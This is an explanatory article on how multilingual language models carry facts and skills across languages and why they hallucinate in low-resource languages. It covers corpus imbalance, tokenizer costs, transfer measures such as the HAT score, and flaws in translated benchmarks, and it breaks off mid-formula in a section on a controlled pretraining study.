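# Cross-lingual transfer and hallucination in low-resource languages

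## What carries over between languages and what counts as a hallucination

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a language model uses in one language something it learned in another. Multilingual models depend on it because most of their training text is in English and a few other languages, while people ask them questions in hundreds more. Abilities and facts do not carry over equally well. When a fact does not carry over, the model often gives a fluent but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

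In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, which is in Texas. The model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali, and its Urdu answer was also wrong. Albemarle and Harbor Beach are real American towns in other states. So the model interpreted the Hindi and Bengali questions as requests for the name of an American town, and it had the right name stored, since it produced it in English. English is presumably the source language, in which the model learned the fact. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are target languages, in which someone asks the model to use the fact.

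### How much text a language has

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, or little labelled data, for training and testing models. The definition doesn't depend on the number of speakers, which often doesn't match the amount of data available. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.6% of websites in February 2026, with Spanish and German at 6.0% each. An older W3Techs count, published by the news outlet Rest of World, gave Chinese 1.4% of domains and Hindi 0.07%, although these are the second and third most spoken languages in the world.

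These shares depend on how sites are counted. Rest of World counts only each site's primary language, which leaves out any other language versions. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that sites have 1.6 language versions on average, and that the million most visited have 3. The counting method matters less than it might seem for someone building a model, because a model learns only from the text that reaches its training corpus.

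*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus of about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in almost 200 languages. English makes up 55% of the tokens. Its share in three comparable public corpora is 35%, 38% and 78%, so it depends on the compilers' decisions as well as on the web. The training mix for *MrBERT* (2026), a recent multilingual model, has 6.11 trillion tokens, of which 4.12 trillion are English and 0.64 billion are Irish, or more than 6,000 English tokens for each Irish one. The imbalance is also large among languages other than English. *TokEval* (2026) uses a training mix that is meant to resemble real corpora and has 266 times as many bytes of Russian as of Tamil.

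Indian languages show most clearly that the number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has. AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset platform, lists the verified text in a corpus of the country's languages: 12.6 billion tokens for Hindi, 10.6 billion for Bengali, 1.3 billion for Sanskrit, 0.5 million for Kashmiri and 0.3 million for Santali. Very few people speak Sanskrit at home, while Kashmiri and Santali each have millions of speakers. Languages labelled "low-resource" also differ widely in how much text they have. Datta and colleagues class Bengali as resource-poor, yet it has about 20,000 times as much verified text in this corpus as Kashmiri, so a result for Bengali may be a poor guide to Kashmiri.

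Nearly two thirds of that Indian corpus, 162.7 of 251.3 billion tokens, is synthetic. Synthetic, or model-generated, data is text that one model has written or translated and that is used to train or test another. The corpus has 292 million verified tokens and 11.7 billion synthetic ones for Assamese, but no synthetic text for Kashmiri or Santali, so in this case the extra text went to languages that already had a fair amount.

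The little text available in small languages also comes from a narrow range of sources. In up to 25 of the language datasets in HPLT 3.0, more than half the documents come from biblical websites, and in seven at least a quarter come from Wikipedia. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that most of the available training text for under-served languages is religious. A model can learn a good deal of grammar from scripture, but not facts such as the county seats of Texas. Wikipedia's coverage also has gaps, even in its larger editions. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) compared the July 2023 Wikipedias of twelve widely used languages and drew from each a sample of 100 regularly read articles that had no counterpart in the other eleven.

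Even these counts may be too high, because software assigns the language labels. Readers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 by hand estimated that 66% to 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. They estimated 4% to 11% for Yoruba and close to zero for most of the larger languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight common language identifiers and found that none worked well on all kinds of text.

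### How a model learns from the text, and what a rare script costs

Training starts with the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units, called tokens, that the model reads and writes. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full (about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5). The developers then freeze the vocabulary. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across the whole corpus, and most of its knowledge of words, grammar and facts comes from this stage. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples of requests with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of just continuing the text.

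A language with little text in the tokenizer's sample gets few merges, so its common words never become single units and the tokenizer splits them into short pieces. If the script is also rare, the pieces can be single bytes, and an Ethiopic character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, while an English letter takes one. The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, which *The Token Tax* (2025) defines as the number of tokens divided by the number of words. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) computed fertility for African languages on about 2,000 professionally translated sentences with the same content in every language. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5's tokenizer and the number of words that fit into a 128,000-token context window (the most text a model can take in at once).

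| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Relative to English | Words in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,108 |
| Hausa | Latin | 1.64 | 1.35 | 77,821 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.26 | 1.85 | 56,680 |
| Bambara | Latin | 2.41 | 1.98 | 53,033 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,272 |
| Bambara | N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 | 11,781 |

Bambara appears twice because people write it in two scripts, and the change of script alone multiplies the number of tokens by about four and a half. Providers charge by the token and models generate tokens one at a time, so price and waiting time both rise with the number of tokens. Somide estimates that an assistant handling a million queries a month would cost about $183,000 a year in English and about $1.35 million in Amharic.

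Those calculations probably overstate the gap for some languages because they use tokens per word, and one Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English. But a gap remains even when the content is the same. Petrov and colleagues (2023), whom Somide cites, found that one language can need up to about fifteen times as many tokens as another for the same text. A figure in *The Token Tax* is more doubtful. In what it presents as a thought exercise, the paper calculates that twice the tokens lead to four times the training cost, assuming that cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. Developers normally cut training text into sequences of fixed length, in which case doubling the tokens roughly doubles the cost.

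A better tokenizer vocabulary removes much of the token penalty for languages whose script it covers. With Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, Amharic needs 2.47 times as many tokens per word as English, down from 7.36. For N'Ko, the ratio is almost unchanged at 8.73. Users can change this only by switching models.

### Skills, facts and what the prompt supplies

Skill transfer carries over an ability, such as doing arithmetic or finding a date in a paragraph, while knowledge transfer carries over a particular fact. A skill is the same procedure in every language and appears in training in many forms, whereas a fact may appear in only one language. Goldman and colleagues use the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Of the twelve Wikipedias they compared, only the German one has an article on him. A model asked about him in German can draw on German text, but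 a model asked in Hindi needs knowledge transfer to use what it learned in German.

The Irion County question fits the same pattern. The skill of reading the question carried over into Hindi and Bengali but the fact did not, though one question is only an illustration.

A model can answer from stored knowledge, which it retained from training, or from supplied knowledge, which is in the prompt, for instance in a document that the user or a search system has pasted in. A test of stored knowledge is called "closed-book". Goldman and colleagues tested both kinds with questions about facts that only one of the twelve Wikipedias covers, and counted a success only when the model was right in both the source and the target language. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, succeeded closed-book on 34.5% of the items. Naming the source language in the prompt raised this to 41.4%, and adding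 the title of the source article raised it to 47.4%. With the relevant passage in the prompt, the model succeeded on 94.3%. Newer models may well do better closed-book, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the answers, which is not ideal, but a lenient judge is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. The model could read across languages almost without fault, but it mostly lacked access to the facts. There are several possible reasons why that access fails.

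### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is fluent output that is false, or that the text given to the model does not support. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, follow an earlier survey in calling the first a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination. Naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia is a factuality hallucination, because the capital is Riyadh. If a model is given a sentence saying that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems, and is then asked what harm plastic pollution does, the answer that it disrupts recycling in cities is a faithfulness hallucination. That answer may be true in some places, but the sentence does not mention recycling or cities.

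Several other faults can look like hallucination. Bad grammar is one, but a Yoruba sentence can name the right town or the wrong one however good its grammar is.

Answering in the wrong language can also be counted as a hallucination. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, so they wrote special instructions in each language to prevent it. This mattered because their marking rule accepts an answer only if it contains the reference answer letter for letter. If a model had answered the Hindi question with "Mertzon" in Latin letters, the rule would have counted the answer as a hallucination. One of Alansari and Luqman's examples of faithfulness hallucination is a model that is asked to translate a text into Arabic and answers in English. That is a failure to follow an instruction, which needs a different remedy from an invented fact.

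Datta and colleagues took about 5,000 four-option questions in the sciences and humanities and labelled every wrong choice a hallucination. But a model that chose at random would be wrong three times in four without inventing anything, and a wrong choice can come from a slip in calculation as well as from a false belief. Alansari and Luqman themselves say that hallucination is less frequent in tasks with fixed options, which leave less room for fabrication. Datta and colleagues define a hallucination as any response that does not match the reference. This definition includes an honest "I don't know", although such an abstention is the opposite of making something up.

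These choices affect comparisons between languages. Wrong-language answers and plain guesses are probably more common in languages where a model has seen little text, so a study that counts them as hallucinations will tend to show a steeper rise in hallucination from English to Bengali than a study that counts only invented facts.

The answer key can also distort the comparison. Test data is called gold if people labelled it and silver if a model did. The Irion County question comes from a set of 7,374 English questions that Datta and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, translate into four languages along with the reference answers, so outside English the key is largely silver. Speakers of the languages checked 600 of the translations and found about 90% correct, with a low of 80% for the Hindi questions about official languages. Most of the errors were variant spellings of names,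 which under a letter-for-letter rule can cause a right answer to be counted as a hallucination. In a separate check, the marking rule matched human judgement in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages, so marking errors may explain part of any measured gap of a few points. Goldman and colleagues also had a model draft and translate their questions, but people then verified every item. The resulting set is close to gold but much smaller, with 384 questions in the source languages.

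Someone building or evaluating a model in a low-resource language can start by measuring how much carries over from the source language, then find out why the model has a fact in one language but not in another. The next steps are to estimate how often the model hallucinates, using the same definition in every language, and to find a way to flag unreliable answers or get the model to abstain. There is a sound basis for choosing a remedy only after these steps. If the remedy is more training data written by a model, the remaining work is to generate the text, filter it, and have speakers of the language check what is left.

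## Measuring how much carries over to the target language

Testers measure transfer by asking a model the same questions in the source and target languages and comparing the results. Researchers summarise that comparison in four main ways, and a new model can be better than an old one by one measure but not by another. The tests also contain translation and marking errors, and some published gaps between languages come mostly from those errors.

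### Four measures and a worked example

A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Let s be its pass-rate on a question in the source language (the share of attempts it gets right) and t its pass-rate on the same question in the target language. With all sums and averages taken over the questions, the measures are:

- Target accuracy = average of t
- Cross-lingual gap = average of s − average of t
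- Transfer score = sum of (s × t) ÷ sum of s
- HAT score = sum of (s × t) ÷ sum of (s × s)

Goldman and colleagues defined the transfer score for single attempts as the number of questions the model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in the source language. The formula above gives the expected score if attempts in the two languages are independent.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) introduce the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*. They plot each question as a point, with s on the horizontal axis and t (averaged over the target languages) on the vertical, and fit the best straight line through the origin. Their general definition of the score is 2∫₀¹ E[t | s] ds, or twice the area under the curve of expected target pass-rates. This gives every level of source difficulty the same weight, however many questions fall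 on it. For a straight line of slope m, the area is m/2, so the score is the slope. If the slope is 0.7, a model that answers a question correctly half the time in English will answer it correctly about 35% of the time in the target language.

Suppose a tester asks an older and a newer model four questions, ten times each, in English and in Hindi, with these pass-rates:

| Question | Older model, English | Older model, Hindi | Newer model, English | Newer model, Hindi |
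|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The older model averages 50% in English and 35% in Hindi, a gap of 15 points. Its sum of s × t is 0.80 + 0.18 + 0.08 + 0 = 1.06. Dividing this by the sum of s (2.0) gives a transfer score of 0.53, and dividing it by the sum of s × s (1.52) gives a HAT score of 0.70. The newer model averages 75% in English and 55% in Hindi, a gap of 20 points. Its sum of s × t is 2.1 and both divisors are 3.0, so both scores are 0.70.

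The HAT score, which hasn't moved, best describes what happened. The newer model became reliable in English on questions 2 and 3, and its Hindi answers improved roughly in proportion. Transfer looks better by target accuracy and the transfer score, which have risen, but worse by the gap, which has widened. Question 4 drops out of both the transfer score and the HAT score because s is zero, so neither measure counts a fact that the model knows only in Hindi.

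The formulas also show why the transfer score runs low. It equals the HAT score multiplied by the sum of s × s over the sum of s, a factor that is 1 only if the model is always right or always wrong on each question. If a model has perfect transfer, so that t = s on every question, and its source pass-rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its transfer score is ∫s² ds ÷ ∫s ds = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3. Bajpai and colleagues print 43 for this case, but their formula gives about 67. The model would fall short by the same third with no change of language, because if a tester asked it every question twice in English, a correct first answer would be followed by a correct second one only two thirds of the time. Repeating the questions in the source language therefore gives a useful baseline for a transfer score.

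The right measure depends on the decision. Someone choosing a model for Hindi speakers should mostly look at target accuracy, since a model that knows very little won't help them, even if it transfers that knowledge well. Someone comparing target languages within one model can also use the simpler measures because, as Bajpai and colleagues point out, source-language performance is the same for every target language. The HAT score is most useful for comparing how well different models transfer.

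### Testing whether facts carry over

A test of knowledge transfer needs facts that the model learned in only one language. Goldman and colleagues' test, ECLeKTic, takes them from articles that appear in only one of twelve Wikipedia language editions, and each question draws on an article's first ten sentences. Annotators kept only questions about something particular to that language's speakers and added any context other readers would need, such as changing "Ambev" to "the Brazilian brewing company Ambev". The people who checked the translations used English as an intermediate language. The set has 384 questions (64 from Hindi and only 16 from German), or 4,608 counting translations.

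In the original results, from early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro was right in both languages on 41.6% of the items and had a transfer score of 65.0%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had 38.8% and 67.0%. Small open models had much lower transfer scores, with 40.3% for Gemma 2 9B and 17.2% for OLMo 2 7B. All these averages are probably slightly too high, because the 4,608 versions include each question in its own source language, where transfer succeeds by definition. Leaving those out would lower Gemini's 65.0% to about 62%.

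Transfer varied greatly between pairs of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score ranged from 23.5% for facts from Portuguese sources when the question was in Japanese to 100% for facts from German sources when the question was in Indonesian, though the second figure rests on at most 16 questions. Indonesian did about as well as the European languages even though it isn't related to German, with which it shares an alphabet, so sharing a script seems to matter more than being related. Transfer also depended on direction, with an average score of 78.6% for facts from Hindi sources when the question was in another language and 59.6% for facts from other languages when the question was in Hindi.

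ECLeKTic's weak point is its assumption that a model has not read a fact in Hindi if Hindi Wikipedia has no article about it. The fact may still appear on a Hindi news site, and a model that learned it there would get credit for transfer that never took place. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LiveCLKTBench* by teaching models new facts. They collected films, songs and sports results from at least six months after the end of a model's training data, and dropped any that the model could already describe. They then trained the model further on documents about the rest in one language and asked four-option questions in the others.

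Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had average transfer scores between 0.567 and 0.747. Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than between English, French and Spanish. It was often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Because the researchers controlled where the models learned each fact, these results are better evidence than ECLeKTic's that the direction of transfer matters.

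The scores from the two tests aren't comparable, however. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, scored 23.5% for transfer on ECLeKTic and 74.7% on this test. Random guessing would get a quarter of this test's four-option questions right, and some are easy to guess, such as one about the recurring theme of a pop song's lyrics. The model had also just gone through the test's documents up to five times, whereas it may have seen an ECLeKTic fact only in passing.

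### Whether newer and larger models transfer better

Bajpai and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used the HAT score to compare 20 models from five families. Each model answered every question ten times. The questions came from ECLeKTic, which tests factual knowledge, and from two tests that depend more on reasoning. MGSMv2 is a corrected set of 250 school arithmetic problems in English and ten other languages, and MMLU-ProX-Lite has 588 multiple-choice exam questions in each of 29 languages. On all three tests, a model's accuracy in the source language closely predicted its average accuracy in the target languages (R² above 0.94). A higher score in Hindi or Swahili is therefore mostly a sign that the model has improved in general.

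Target accuracy can be a misleading measure of transfer, as OpenAI's two open models show. Target accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.0% for GPT-OSS 20B to 25.4% for the larger GPT-OSS 120B, and the transfer score rose from 53.5% to 61.0%. Their HAT scores were 80.1 and 82.2 out of 100, a difference well within the margin of error. The larger model knew more facts and recalled them more reliably, but it carried over about the same share of what it knew.

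The gap can also make a weak model look better at transfer than a stronger one. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, it widened from 2.7 points for Gemma 3 1B to 6.4 points for Gemma 3 27B, although the HAT score rose from 58.4 to 77.2. The 1B model's gap was small because it got only about 17% right in English, where guessing among ten options gives 10%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Model size helped less than accuracy in the target language suggests, and the reasoning that some models write out before answering helped more. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a HAT score of 60.4 on ECLeKTic without this reasoning and 81.7 with it. The gain does not seem to come from translating the question into English first, since Bajpai and colleagues did not see the model translate whole questions.

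To look for progress over time, they divided the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025. They then used a fitting procedure that could move some of the newer models into the older group if that described the data better. From the older group to the newer one, the median HAT score rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on the arithmetic problems and from 0.75 to 0.93 on the exam questions, so they call both tests nearly solved. They found no such trend on ECLeKTic.

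That contrast depends partly on the fitting procedure. When the models are divided strictly by date, the median on ECLeKTic also rises, from 65.2 to 75.0, compared with 73.2 to 88.4 on the exam questions. Transfer of facts has therefore improved too, though less than transfer of reasoning on the exam questions. Even the strict comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because all eight older models are open, some of them very small, while eight of the twelve newer entries are commercial Gemini and Claude models. Within the Gemma family, the gain on ECLeKTic was modest, from 63.8 for Gemma 3 27B to 68.6 for the later Gemma 4 31B.

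The effect of script also differs between facts and skills. On ECLeKTic, the average HAT score was 79.1 for target languages that share the source language's script and 61.7 for those that don't. On the arithmetic problems the scores were 89.6 and 89.1, and on the exam questions 79.0 and 80.9. A different script apparently makes a stored fact harder to reach, perhaps because the names in the fact look different, but hardly affects a calculation whose numbers are all in the question.

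The HAT score requires ten attempts per question, which takes ten times as much computation as a single attempt. Its margins of error are wide for weak models. Gemma 3 1B, for example, scored 48.2 on ECLeKTic, with a 95% interval from 34.9 to 61.0. The method also works poorly when a model gets nearly everything right in English, because the results then have too little spread to fit a line. On the arithmetic problems, the ranking of models changed considerably when Bajpai and colleagues no longer forced the line through the origin. If test questions have leaked into the training data in several languages, the score will rise without any real transfer.

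### Skills under a heavier load

A nearly solved test may be too easy. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that can be made as long as needed. In one, a merchant's wealth changes with each of several hundred transactions, listed out of order. In another, the model has to follow a sequence of keys through a set of rooms. The puzzles come from a few sentence templates, which native speakers checked in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu. People and places have labels such as A1234 instead of names, so the spelling of names can't cause errors. A script marks the answers.

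All four models tested were nearly perfect in every language on the shortest puzzles and failed on the longest, so gaps between languages appeared only at intermediate lengths. Gemini 3 Flash had HAT scores above 98 on both reasoning tests in Bajpai and colleagues' study, but its accuracy on the room puzzle was up to 53 points lower in Hindi than in English. The largest gap, 61 points, was for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the merchant puzzle in Arabic. Across the models and puzzles, Tamil and Telugu tended to have the largest gaps.

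A tiny difference in the error rate per step could produce this pattern. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in English and 0.2% in Telugu. After 10 steps it is still right 99% of the time in English and 98% in Telugu, a difference that would be hard to notice. After 300 steps it is right 74% and 55% of the time. After 3,000 steps the rates are 5% and 0.2%, and the gap has almost closed again.

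The gaps that Jain and colleagues report overstate the typical difference, because they are the largest found anywhere on the fitted curves. Many combinations of model, puzzle and language showed no clear gap, and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored 25 points higher in Chinese than in English on one puzzle. Still, skills carry over well on short tasks, such as reading a page of Telugu and doing one calculation, and evidently less reliably on long ones, such as keeping track of several hundred Telugu sentences.

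### Gaps that come from faulty tests

The arithmetic problems in Bajpai and colleagues' study are a repaired version of MGSM, a set of 250 English problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, began with the original version and found large gaps between languages. Strangely, models did worse in French than in Swahili. GPT-5 got 97.6% right in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French.

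The marking script was part of the explanation, because it deleted commas and treated every dot as a decimal point. A French answer of 2.000, meaning two thousand, became 2. Models also sometimes wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, which the script did not convert. Other errors were in the questions. In one German problem, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", and in another the translator had omitted the "not" from a question about how many girls are not in the scouts. The English originals also had flaws, and the researchers reworded 22 of the 250.

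The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after they repaired the questions and the marking.

| Model | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 82.4 → 98.8 | 90.4 → 98.8 | 94.4 → 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 75.6 → 81.2 |

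Fixing the number format alone raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. That leaves French 1.2 points, or three questions, behind English. The smaller models still have real gaps in the languages with less text, most clearly GPT-OSS 20B in Swahili, at 18 points below English.

The repaired set may make the gap look slightly too small. Peter and colleagues looked for errors in questions that most strong models had failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate those questions again, and then checked that models could solve them. This finds many errors, but it can replace a correct and difficult Swahili sentence with one that is easier for models. It also misses errors that don't stop models from answering correctly, such as a "Tuesday" that had become "Thursday" in German. Having speakers check every question, including the ones models get right,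 avoids both problems but costs more.

Translation errors can do more damage in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar. If a word is translated one way in the instruction and another way in the calendar, the task may be impossible. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) had a model translate an English agent test into ten languages, then estimated how much harm the translation did.

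Seven agents had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Every agent did worse outside English, with drops ranging from 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for Qwen 3.6 35B. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 82.7% of tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages. The extra failures seldom involved wrong numbers. More often, the agent took too many or too few actions, or wrote a reply that the checking model rejected.

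The researchers then used another model to trace the causes of a sample of Claude's failures by comparing each failed attempt with a successful English one. They attributed 55.4% of the gap to the agent, 34.5% to translation and 10.1% to answer checking. Five people reviewed 140 of these decisions and agreed with 128. In one case, the user asked for events whose titles began with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles. Claude failed all three attempts in each of those languages.

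Checking whether Claude ever succeeds at a task in the target language is useful for debugging a test. Where it never succeeded, translation caused 59% of the failures. Where it succeeded at least once, translation caused only 12%, since one success shows that the task can be solved. Across the whole test, translation made an estimated 6.4% of task-language combinations unsolvable.

Caciolai and colleagues also conclude that the accuracy gap between English and other languages doesn't close as models grow. Across four Qwen 3.5 models, it widened from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. But the raw gap tends to increase whenever English accuracy rises from a low level. The smallest model solved about 18% of tasks in English and 10% in other languages, and the largest solved about 32% and 19%. The share of English accuracy that carried over therefore rose slightly, from about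 55% to 60%.

### Developers' own figures and the languages they leave out

Developers publish few figures by language. The newest are in *Multilingual support*, Anthropic's documentation page for its late-2026 models. It gives each model's score on Global-MMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions, as a percentage of the model's English score. The table shows some of the languages.

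| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On this kind of question, the strongest model does almost as well in other languages as in English, even in Yoruba. The smaller and cheaper models, which many applications use, fall further behind, most of all in the languages with the least text. Reporting results as percentages of the English score also makes the losses look small. Anthropic doesn't give the English scores, but if Haiku 5.5 got 90% right in English, it would get about 78% right in Yoruba, and its share of wrong answers would rise from 10% to about 22%. The models also used their maximum reasoning effort, which would be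 too slow or expensive for many applications.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reported Yoruba scores for older models that were between 52.7% and 80.3% of the English scores. Much of the rise since then is probably real, but the earlier figures come from a different translation of the questions, so the difference between the two tables doesn't measure the rise exactly.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on exam questions translated into 13 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, according to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*. Caciolai and colleagues found no multilingual results in OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

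Most of these tests leave out the languages where transfer is most in doubt. ECLeKTic's twelve languages are all widely used online or have a large Wikipedia, and Hindi is arguably the nearest to low-resource. Guo and colleagues used English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin. The agent test includes Hindi, Indonesian and Turkish but no African language. The arithmetic problems include Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. MMLU-ProX-Lite has the best coverage, with Nepali, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu among its 29 languages, but the HAT study's main results are averages over all the target languages, so a poor result in Wolof would barely affect them. Anthropic's table has 14 languages besides English, although the underlying test covers 42.

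None of these published results is for Amharic, Hausa, Bambara, Kashmiri or Santali. The omission is most serious for facts, because knowledge transfers less well than reasoning in the languages tested. Neither of the two tests of knowledge transfer includes an African language or any South Asian language except Hindi. A high score for Yoruba on exam questions doesn't fill that gap, because the questions are multiple-choice and much of the material is the kind that appears in many languages.

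Someone working in Kashmiri will therefore have to write a test, and the number of questions will limit how small a gap it can detect. With 250 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way. A test of that size can detect a gap as large as GPT-OSS 20B's in Swahili, but it can't reliably distinguish a 2-point gap from no gap.

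## Finding why a known fact is lost in another language

A wrong answer in the target language can have four causes. The model may never have learned the fact. It may have learned the fact in a form so tied to the source language that it can't retrieve it when asked in Hindi. It may recall the fact only weakly, and so answer correctly on some attempts but not others. Or it may recall the fact but write it wrongly in the target language. More training text on the subject would help if the model never learned the fact, but probably not if it only writes the fact wrongly.

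### A test that separates the causes

Before looking for a cause in the model, a tester should have a speaker of the language check the question. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a question about the Rock Basement festival whose Chinese version called the festival "Rock Cellar", which led models to wrong answers. The share of the gap that comes from such faults varies by language. In the agent test of Caciolai and colleagues, the share of the gap that came from the model itself was largest for Turkish and Japanese and smallest for Portuguese and Spanish.

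The tester also needs the right source language, which isn't always English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly identified Rashed Al Shashai as being from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not in English or Swahili. Someone who compared only English and Swahili would conclude that the model had never learned this fact.

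*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) sorts answers by whether a model is right in both English and the question's original language, only in English, only in the original language, or in neither. The test has more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African, and GPT-5.5 translated each question into English. On facts about particular regions, the four commercial models tested were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate in the original language than in English, while most open models did better in English.

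With only one attempt per language, guessing makes this sorting less reliable. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right in both languages on 6% of questions, in exactly one on 38% and in neither on 56%. Asking each question about ten times in each language, preferably without answer options, makes the sorting much more reliable. The table shows what to look for, with English as the source language and Hindi as the target.

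| Cause | Ten attempts in each language | Follow-up that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Wrong in both | The model can't complete the original passage either |
| Tied to English | Right in English; in Hindi, another answer leads or none does | Putting the English spelling of the name in the Hindi question restores the answer |
| Unstable | Right in English; in Hindi, the right answer leads but others are common | The most frequent Hindi answer is correct |
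| Written wrongly | Right in English; in Hindi, the answer is garbled or names something related | The model answers the Hindi question correctly if it may reply in English |

The passage-completion step comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before a fact, and asked them to continue the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model got it right in more than half its attempts at either task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without written-out reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them.

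The definitions account for some of that difference. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four questions, two of which are reversed. A model may know that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which famous band first played there. Even so, a wrong answer in both languages is not enough to show that a fact is missing, because with reasoning the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

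Facts about places with less online coverage are more often missing altogether. Romanou and colleagues found that their 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either language on 13.6% of regional questions. Among countries with many questions, the share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Nineteen of the models are open, many of them small, so the best commercial models may know some of these facts.

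When there is no suitable passage, the model can be given a hint instead. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes giving the model only the first token of the right answer and, as a control, the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type. If only the right token leads to a correct answer, the model probably had the fact stored. This would work less well in Amharic, where the first token may be just part of a letter.

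In the name test, Piratla and colleagues kept names in their source-language form in questions otherwise written in the target language, and two Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. The Irion County question, for example, would have "Irion County" in Latin letters in the middle of a Hindi sentence. Having the model reply in English is a less clean test, because it may also help the model recall the fact. It is therefore worth separately asking the model to write "Mertzon" in Hindi. If it can't, at least part of the problem is in writing the name.

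### Invented facts in a controlled study

Nobody can reliably count how often a fact appears in each language of a huge web corpus. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts about each fact in each language, in the style of adverts, news items and forum replies, and mixed these into ordinary training text. They then trained models on this mixture, with each fact appearing about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, which gave 16 combinations of frequencies with 128 facts in each.

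The researchers trained the models from scratch on equal amounts of two languages and tested them straight after pretraining, with five four-option questions per fact in each language. For questions in language A, they fitted the formula

accuracy = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B + error

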